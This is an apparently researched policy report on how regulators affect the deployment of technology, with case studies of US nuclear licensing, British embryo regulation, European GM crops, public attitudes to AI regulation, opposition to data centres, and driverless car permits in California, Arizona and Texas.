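On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The NRC tightened its rules and enforcement, and the industry started no new plants for decades. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that US plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while later reactors of the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs, excluding interest, rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Lanouette reported in the *Wilson Quarterly* that California's Diablo Canyon plant took 17 years and cost $5.6 billion.

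About a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time of the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, so many plants had to meet new requirements when changes were expensive. A builder who has already poured concrete may have to remove it to meet a new standard.

Three Mile Island can't fully explain the decline in reactor construction, because the industry was already in trouble. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. This evidence doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the NRC's standards had already become more specific during the 1970s.

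### How much of the cost came from regulation

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), gives the most detailed breakdown of US costs. They found that costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its total nuclear capacity. Standard designs also became more expensive with repetition, and in three of the four designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest.

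They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase. A government cost database from 1988 lists several reasons: safety rules multiplied, designs kept changing in response, crews had to redo work, and managers became preoccupied with inspections. It doesn't include estimates of how much each reason contributed.

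Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. They attribute another 30% to research and development, including a new design with a thicker steel shell, and most of the rest to workers becoming less productive for other reasons.

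The 30% for interference could be too low a measure of regulation's effect, since safety rules may also have influenced the new design and lowered workers' morale. The figure also covers only the direct cost of a single building, which made up just 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Still, poor management clearly mattered. One survey found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools and materials, worked in overcrowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

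Some companies also built reactors much faster and more cheaply than others under the same regulator. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

### Demand, interest rates and unfinished designs

Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s and by about 3% after the oil shocks. Utilities usually want 15% to 20% more generating capacity than their peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30% more, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. A utility with that much spare capacity had little reason to finish a reactor quickly, whatever the NRC did.

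Builders had also started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished. A 1978 law then opened the market to independent power producers, which made it harder for utilities to pass the cost of failed projects on to customers.

Interest rates peaked at around 20% in 1979 to 1981. If a company spends an amount *C* evenly over *T* years and borrows at an interest rate *i*, the plant's total cost on completion is

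*C* × (e^(*iT*) − 1)/(*iT*).

At 5% interest, stretching construction from 5 years to 12 raises this total by 21%, and at 10% it raises it by 49%. Because delays caused by regulation added more to the cost when interest rates were high, there is no single correct way to divide the extra cost between regulation and interest rates.

### France and South Korea

Strong safety regulation does not seem to make reactors expensive everywhere. According to the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, including France, and fell continuously in South Korea.

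South Korea began by importing proven foreign designs, and a single utility designs, builds and operates its reactors. France also relied heavily on standard designs. US utilities had separate owners and contractors, and their plants differed even when they used the same reactor model. A company that repeats a design with the same staff should need less time to satisfy a regulator, so some of this advantage may be mistaken for the effect of lighter regulation.

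Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the comparison makes nuclear power look cheaper than it was. It leaves out interest, which adds more to the cost of reactors that take longer to build. They put France's total at €106 billion with interest and other missing costs, compared with €73 billion in the study. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody has independently audited them. Koomey and colleagues conclude that costs rose from the 1970s in almost every country.

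Their objections weaken the claim that other countries avoided rising costs, but not the finding that the United States did unusually badly. The comparison suggests that a country can regulate reactors and still build them more cheaply than the United States did. It does not show how the NRC's capacity affected US costs, because neither side measured how many experts each regulator had or how long its reviews took.

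### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to work efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power's benefits to society, and to improve its schedules for safety evaluations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Act also sets a 25-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

President Trump's order of 23 May 2025 went further. It required the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, with fee caps to enforce the deadline. It also required the agency to cut staff, though teams that license new reactors could grow. The NRC also had to reconsider its radiation standards. It assumes that no dose of radiation is entirely safe and requires companies to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". This kind of standard can make it hard for officials to say when a plant is safe enough.

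The 18-month deadline still isn't binding. The NRC has adopted 18 months as its target for finishing a new reactor's safety evaluation, but it has left fixed deadlines for the final decision to a later rule. The order also gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations. That period ended in November 2026, but the work will continue well into 2027, according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The NRC had 33 rules in progress in May, compared with the usual three to six a year (Power Magazine, *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026).

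Contested hearings used to wait for the technical review and often took years. Under a final NRC rule, they will start as soon as practicable after the agency admits an objection, and most should end in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). This could save months without reducing what an applicant has to prove.

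### The TerraPower permit

TerraPower received the first US construction permit for a commercial-scale advanced reactor, a sodium-cooled design to be built in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The dates below come from Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026), ANS's *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) and an NRC announcement (2025).

| Event or target | Date | Months after acceptance |
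|---|---|---|
| Company applies | March 2024 | n/a |
| NRC accepts the application | May 2024 | 0 |
| Original target for the review | August 2026 | 27 |
| Target set in February 2025 | June 2026 | 25 |
| Target set in July 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 19 |
| NRC announces its safety evaluation | 1 December 2025 | About 18 |
| Commissioners approve the permit | 4 March 2026 | About 22 |

TerraPower's *NRC Approves the Natrium® Reactor Construction Permit* (2026) says the review took 18 months, a figure that leaves out the three months between the safety evaluation and the vote. The NRC still finished five months earlier than it had first planned, but it would have been about four months late by the executive order's standard, which counts time to a final decision. TerraPower had also worked with NRC staff for years before applying, and it still needs an operating licence.

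The faster permit may not bring the reactor into use much sooner. TerraPower started non-nuclear construction in June 2024 and expects to finish the project in 2030, three years after the government's original target.

### Staff, instructions or political pressure

A larger staff is the least likely explanation for the quicker review. The NRC's direct safety staff fell by about 7% between the budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026, mainly through resignations. The review itself may not have had fewer people, though, because much of it took place before fiscal 2026 began. The agency may also have moved staff to work on new reactors, since its total budget rose by $27 million, partly to support that work.

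The first cut in the schedule came three months before the executive order, after staff finished a draft of the safety evaluation early, so the order can't explain it. The second and larger cut came 39 days after the order, so the new instructions and the pressure behind them probably contributed. TerraPower also credits its complete application, its quick answers and the dedication of NRC staff. A single review isn't enough to determine how many months each factor saved.

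The NRC sped up some licence renewals for existing reactors partly by doing less. It used shorter environmental assessments, which don't include the public meeting or the chance to comment on a draft that come with a full environmental statement.

### Concerns about independence

The order requires the NRC to work on its new rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who objected that this was contrary to law and to long-standing practice at independent agencies. If the president can dismiss commissioners at any time, they may find it harder to vote against a project he wants.

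The order also cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a November rule that limits the committee's reviews to important safety issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman supported the change. The rule could free experts from routine work, but it also removes an independent check on designs that officials wrongly consider familiar.

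The agency has faced political pressure before. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts how enforcement grew stricter after the accident and how a Republican Congress attacked that enforcement in the 1990s. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the current work is rushed. It will take years to learn whether faster reviews miss safety problems, because the reactors have yet to run.

### What carries over to AI

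The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows that money and expertise don't make a regulator quick when its main duty is to prevent harm and it has no duty to decide on time. Skilled staff can always find another question worth asking, and the applicant has to pay to answer it. But the record doesn't show that hiring more reviewers slowed reactor deployment, because the agency's rules, the industry's management and the market for electricity all changed over the same period.

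Much of the damage to reactor projects also came from features that AI lacks, such as a decade of construction on one site with borrowed money. Requirements that changed partway through a project are a closer parallel to AI. A developer that learns of a new safety standard after training a model may have to repeat weeks of work and could lose much of the model's most profitable period. The US order on frontier AI also sets no deadline for a decision, so a larger testing staff could either finish early or keep looking for problems.

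## Public consent: embryo research, modified crops and AI

The drug and nuclear regulators mostly affect how long companies wait to sell or build something the law already allows. Legislators, retailers and local councils can refuse a technology altogether, sometimes for decades. A trusted regulator that prevented such a refusal could speed up deployment even if its own reviews took years. British embryo research is probably the best example. Modified crops in Europe suggest that a well-qualified regulator can still fail to win consent.

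### Embryo research in Britain

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, public excitement soon gave way to a more critical view of IVF, which contributed to calls for tighter oversight. IVF also left clinics with spare embryos, and someone had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and it reported two years later.

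The committee declined to answer the most divisive question, when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that it asked instead up to what stage it was justifiable to destroy an embryo. The committee recommended a licensing authority and a limit of 14 days after fertilisation. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* explains that an embryo starts to form distinct layers of cells on about day 15, after which it can no longer split into twins. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* gives another reason, that the nervous system begins to develop at about 17 days and the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. People could accept the limit for either reason, and inspectors could check compliance simply by counting days.

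The report alone did not secure permission for embryo research. In February 1985 members of Parliament (MPs) voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research. The bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists and patients began to campaign for research. In April 1990 MPs chose regulated research over a ban by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 wrote the 14-day limit into law and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research.

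The HFEA didn't start work until 1991, so its record can't explain that vote. MPs were relying on the promise of a strict regulator, and perhaps on the record of the voluntary one. Researchers had also just reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened for inherited disease, which made the benefits easier to see. The 1990 decision is therefore evidence that clear limits and legal authority can win consent, but weaker evidence that a regulator's staff and expertise can.

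### Mitochondrial donation

A later decision, on mitochondrial donation, is a test of the HFEA's own record. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe, incurable disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or newly fertilised egg into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria, so any resulting child has DNA from three people.

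Most of the dates up to 2015 come from *Research into Policy* (2015) by Craven, Herbert and colleagues, members of the Newcastle group that developed the treatment. They wrote it partly to rebut critics who thought Parliament had rushed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2004 | The Newcastle team applies for a research licence |
| September 2005 | The HFEA grants it |
| 2008 | Parliament gives itself a way to allow the treatment later, by passing regulations |
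| November 2010 | The government receives a request to use that power |
| 2011 to 2014 | An expert panel convened by the HFEA publishes three scientific reviews |
| June 2012 | The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports clinical use |
| March 2013 | The HFEA reports general public support after a consultation |
| February 2015 | The Commons approves the regulations by 382 to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48 |
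| March 2017 | The HFEA licenses the Newcastle clinic |
| February 2018 | News emerges of the first approvals for individual patients |
| July 2025 | The Newcastle team reports eight births |

The expert panel concluded each time that it had no evidence the technique was unsafe, which is weaker than evidence that it was safe. Parliament could accept this because it was not approving any particular treatment. The HFEA would still judge each clinic and patient, so an MP who supported the principle but worried about safety could vote yes. A capable regulator could plausibly win permission this way, but only if legislators believe it will sometimes refuse.

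The process took more than six years, from the request to the government to the clinic's licence. *Sharpening the cutting edge* notes that every amendment to the Act needs a debate and a majority in Parliament. The HFEA moved faster where the law already allowed the work. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats* describes the first application to edit genes in human embryos for research, which a London scientist made in September 2015 and the HFEA approved the following February.

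The 14-day limit has also held research back. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab, so the limit had little effect on research. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* reports that two teams came close in 2016. Both ended their experiments by day 14, and the law required the British team to stop.

### The United States without an embryo regulator

An American government advisory board recommended a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979, five years before the Warnock report. Federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund IVF research, but the board lapsed in 1980, so no federal money went to such research for more than a decade. Since 1996 Congress has renewed a ban on federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

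Private American clinics and laboratories faced much less national control than British ones. American IVF grew into a large industry without a body like the HFEA, so IVF itself did not need a trusted regulator. The lack of one may have mattered more for mitochondrial donation. The FDA asked an expert committee to study the ethics, and in February 2016 the committee concluded that limited trials could be acceptable. But although the FDA had the scientists to judge the treatment, Congress had barred it two months earlier from even reviewing applications to use embryos with heritable genetic changes.

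A New York doctor used the treatment before Britain did, transferring an embryo in Mexico. The baby was born in April 2016, seven years before news of the first British births. Britain had the trusted regulator but used the treatment later. It did gain a lawful programme that can follow the children's health and publish the results.

This comparison can't show how much the HFEA contributed. Abortion has divided American politics far more than British politics, and a country that already tolerates embryo research will find it easier to create a regulator for it. The change in Parliament between 1985 and 1990 is better evidence because it happened within one country in five years, though a campaign was also under way.

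### Modified crops in Europe

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and the ministry responsible for food safety also promoted farming. That autumn, genetically modified American soybeans reached European ports unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones.

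The timing only partly supports the many accounts that blame the BSE scandal for Europe's rejection of modified crops. British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes in February 1996. It was cheaper than its rivals and sold well for about two years after the BSE announcement, until a wider campaign against modified food took hold in 1998. Lost trust probably made people readier to believe the campaign, but shoppers seem to have accepted a modified product when they could see what it was and had a reason to buy it.

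The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU wrote those rules, and in 2002 it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to give scientific advice independent of governments and industry. This increased state capacity and was partly meant to restore public confidence.

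Approvals for growing modified crops remained very rare. EFSA assesses the risks, but the European Commission proposes each decision and national governments vote on it. They have almost never reached the required majority for or against a crop. The Commission has then usually approved imports, mostly for animal feed, but it has been much more hesitant about cultivation. In 2001 a company applied for approval to grow an insect-resistant maize called 1507, and EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the crop and only five supported it. Under the voting rules this wasn't enough to reject it, yet the Commission never approved it. The only modified crop that European farmers still grow is a maize approved in 1998, before the halt. A 2015 law let countries ban cultivation on their own territory without disputing EFSA's science, and more than half did so.

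Public opinion didn't recover either. In a 2010 EU survey, 61% of respondents disagreed that governments should encourage modified food, and 23% agreed.

### Would a stronger regulator have helped?

More scientists at EFSA would probably have changed little, because governments already had plenty of favourable scientific opinions. Many opponents objected to things EFSA had no power to judge, such as companies' control over seed, the effects on small farms and the lack of any benefit to shoppers. A regulator with a reputation for refusing products might have done better if it had existed before 1996, because people had already taken sides by the time EFSA was founded in 2002.

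Britain's Parliament also voted once on the principle of embryo research and left individual cases to the HFEA, whereas European governments vote on each modified crop. Each crop therefore reopens the dispute, and a minister who votes yes gets the blame. The HFEA also enforced a limit that answered the moral objection for enough MPs to win the vote, and it could point to families who would benefit.

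The United States chose a lighter approach in 1986, when the White House decided that existing agencies could regulate modified organisms under existing laws. From 1992 the FDA mostly relied on companies to consult it voluntarily about modified foods. Farmers adopted the crops quickly. According to the US Department of Agriculture, herbicide-tolerant soybeans covered 17% of the country's soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and more than 90% by 2007.

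American trust in regulators may have helped the technology spread, but these figures don't measure trust. Farmers chose the seed because it made weeding easier. Most people never had to consent to the technology, and shoppers seldom knew what they were buying, since national labelling became compulsory only in 2022.

### What people say about AI

Most Americans want AI regulated. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, up six points in less than a year, while 12% want less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports another autumn survey, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

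Americans have much less faith in their current government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, presumably because the White House had changed hands. A regulator whose credibility depends on who is president would struggle to do what the HFEA did. Navigator Research's respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and industry.

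People also have to know about a regulator before it can reassure them. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports a German survey in which 68% of respondents lacked confidence in official efforts to control AI's risks.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation. The preference for government regulation over company self-regulation was only about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. These answers don't show whether people would use more AI under the rules they prefer.

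### Experiments on oversight and use

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary a product's oversight and ask people whether they would use it. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair.

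| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| A clinician present | 18.4 points |
| FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

FDA approval clearly made the AI more attractive, but a private hospital's certificate worked just as well. People seem to value a respected check, whoever performs it. Participants had to choose a visit that involved AI, so the results show that approved AI would take customers from unapproved AI, but provide little evidence about whether more people would use AI in total.

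In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) partly filled this gap. They also showed 340 patients labels for a heart-monitoring device one at a time, with no rival device to compare. Information about regulatory approval increased trust and the intention to use the device.

Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, tested whether people's willingness to use a product depends on the law that governs it. They asked 1,734 Americans and Europeans about an imaginary app that would read and improve their emails. Willingness to use it was 8 to 11 points higher if the data were stored in the EU rather than in Hong Kong, though some of this gap may reflect feelings about Hong Kong more than opinions of its privacy law. The EU's advantage over the United States was only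 4 or 5 points.

Certification labels have a similar effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a "trustworthy AI" label. In the first, with 128 volunteers recruited largely through social media, the label raised people's intention to use a system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, with 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, the gain was about half as large. People who had seen a labelled system also became less willing to use one without a label, so labelled products may draw some of their gain from unlabelled ones.

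A label can lower demand too. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people smart fridges and voice assistants with trustworthiness ratings from low to high. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling one. Buyers apparently give an untested product some benefit of the doubt, which they would withdraw if a regulator published poor results.

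One experiment suggests the opposite. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?* describes a survey that gave randomly chosen American managers information about AI regulation. All four versions, from existing liability law to a proposed new statute, reduced the number of business processes in which managers intended to use AI, especially in smaller firms. Managers who received the information also attached more importance to safety.

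These results are compatible, because a patient learns from an approval that somebody has checked the product, while a manager learns from news of a law that there may be costs and lawsuits. Business use might therefore rise if a regulator approved specific products and thereby limited the buyer's liability, but fall if it only announced duties. General reassurance seems to achieve little. In a Belgian experiment reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust in government projects.

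All these experiments measured stated choices about imaginary products or plans. People may care less about a certificate when a useful tool is free and their colleagues already have it.

### A billion users without consent

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them started without knowing whether any public body had tested it. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over the same period, confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell. In 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

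This is strong evidence against the view that chatbots need a trusted regulator to find users. Use might have grown even faster with one, but distrust has not stopped it. People can try a chatbot even if their neighbours disapprove, whereas embryo research needed a majority in Parliament and modified crops needed the agreement of governments and supermarkets. Voters hadn't refused even the AI products that reached Europe late, which were delayed mainly because companies were wary of the law.

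Organisations that could be liable for a model's mistakes, such as hospitals, are more likely to hold back from using it. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* argues that independent oversight is essential to AI adoption in Britain and reports that public bodies repeatedly raise questions about the technology's regulation, ethics and legality.

Consent could also become more important after a disaster. Public trust in driverless cars fell after a single accident, and legislators who have tolerated frontier models might stop after a serious attack that used one. A respected regulator might then persuade them to choose a narrow remedy over a ban. Nobody can test this in advance, but the British and European cases suggest the regulator would need to have earned its reputation before the disaster.

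### Data centres

Public opposition already limits the construction of data centres for AI. A data centre usually needs local permission, so opponents can block one by winning over a town council. By October 2026, nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Collins (2026), in *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*, reported in June that state bills to restrict data centres were struggling to pass while local campaigns succeeded.

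*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth that amount in the first three months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. It also lists 833 opposition groups. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months. Both counts overstate how much computing power opponents have prevented, because they include delayed projects and because a developer that loses one site may find another.

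Fewer data centres would affect frontier models indirectly, by making computing power scarcer. That could delay the training of later models or make existing ones more expensive to run, but it wouldn't delay the release of a model that a company has already trained.

A better AI regulator probably wouldn't calm this opposition. Residents commonly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land, which a body that tests models for hacking ability can't address. Competent utility regulators and planning offices might help more, for example by making developers pay for new power lines. But some of the anger is about AI itself. *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026) shows people in Maryland demonstrating against artificial intelligence on 18 July, the same day that others protested against data centres in California. The Center for American Progress,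 which wants Congress to regulate frontier models, concedes that doing so won't by itself resolve the distrust behind these protests.

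## Driverless cars: permits in California and elsewhere

Driverless taxis are an AI product that already needs a government permit in some places and very little permission in others. California requires permits from two agencies, and Britain had to pass a new law before anyone could run a commercial service. Arizona and Texas at first required little more than insurance and an assurance that the cars could obey traffic law. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, operates in all three US states, so differences in deployment between them are unlikely to come from the technology alone.

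### California's two sets of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the car may carry passengers and whether the operator may charge them.

| Permit | What it allows | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Tests with a trained person at the wheel | Test drivers with training and good records |
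| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of tests with a driver |
| DMV deployment | Commercial use | 50,000 more miles, without a driver |
| CPUC pilot | Free rides for the public | A DMV testing permit |
| CPUC deployment | Paid rides | A DMV deployment permit |

The California DMV set the distances in rules it adopted in April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. To offer either kind of driverless passenger service, they also need a plan for protecting passengers, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

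The state took years to create these permits. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates the law on testing to 2012 and the DMV's driverless rules to April 2018. The CPUC didn't create its permit for paid rides until November 2020. For more than two and a half years, no company could have charged passengers, even if it met the DMV's rules.

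Waymo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on 12 December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and got it 241 days later. *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) shows that public comments took up the first 49 days. The CPUC checked that the application was complete and that the passenger safety plan was reasonable, but it didn't test how well the cars drove. This fits the view that requiring another approval can slow a release without adding any testing.

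San Francisco wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the roads at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps. CPUC staff decided these objections weren't valid grounds for a protest, and the commissioners approved the permit three to one. The city then asked the CPUC to suspend its decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that Waymo could already give free driverless rides across the city at any hour. The wait for the permit therefore delayed Waymo's income more than its deployment.

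A later expansion took about as long. The CPUC approved service across the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California in August 2026, at least seven months after the DMV did (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo wasn't ready to launch in all of those places anyway.

### Arizona and Texas

In 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, issued an executive order that invited companies to test self-driving cars and set few conditions. From March 2018, a company that wanted to remove the driver had to confirm in writing that its cars met federal standards, would obey traffic law and could stop safely if the system failed. A 2021 law made similar terms permanent.

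A 2017 Texas law stopped cities from regulating driverless cars and required the cars to have insurance, a data recorder and the ability to follow traffic law. In 2025 the legislature moved somewhat closer to California's approach by requiring companies to get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. Companies still certify their own compliance, but the state can restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

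| State | First paid driverless rides | Crashes reported to the federal regulator since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | October 2020 (Waymo) | 435 |
| California | June 2022 (Cruise) | 1,352 |
| Texas | December 2022 (Cruise) | 237 |

Arizona's first launch came about 20 months before California's, which is some evidence that California's permits slowed the first launch there. But Texas had the fewest requirements and launched last, so companies evidently had other reasons for choosing a city. Phoenix has dry weather and wide streets, and Cruise and Waymo were both based near San Francisco. California probably became the largest market. By September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California State Assembly.

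The same paper's crash counts aren't adjusted for the miles driven in each state, so they can't show which state's cars are safest. Most of the crashes were minor. Nationwide, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths.

The effect of California's rules is easier to see with trucks, because the state banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, had already been testing in Texas since 2025 (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026). California issued its first truck-testing permits in August, to Aurora and its rival Kodiak. A few days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). In this case, the permit procedure let companies into a market that the state's own ban had closed to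 them.

### The death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars with safety drivers on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. The California DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When the software finally identified the danger, Uber's programming made it wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. Uber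 had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

The investigators gave the driver's inattention as the main cause, and also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. But Uber had obtained a California testing permit in 2017 and still held it on the night of the accident. At the time, the permit covered matters such as insurance and driver training. Officials didn't examine how the software handled pedestrians, so requiring the same permit in Arizona might not have saved Herzberg.

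Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days later. The company had already stopped its tests everywhere. It closed its Arizona programme in May and agreed to sell its self-driving business in 2020. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Waymo kept testing in Arizona and opened its driverless service to the public there two and a half years after the accident.

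### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, received California's first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) limited Cruise to 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and in reasonable weather. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, at the same meeting where it approved Waymo's permit.

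Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, stopped at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The DMV negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

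Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city. It never got its California driverless permits back. General Motors ended its funding for the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The suspension was an important cause of Cruise's failure, but General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. A company with a richer owner might have waited for its permits and tried again.

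### Did suspending one company protect the others?

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Cruise's permits as suspended and those of Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, as still active. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight months after Cruise's suspension, and started in Los Angeles that November. The suspension didn't stop the industry. It may also have helped Waymo politically, because state officials could answer San Francisco's complaints by pointing out that they had taken Cruise off the road.

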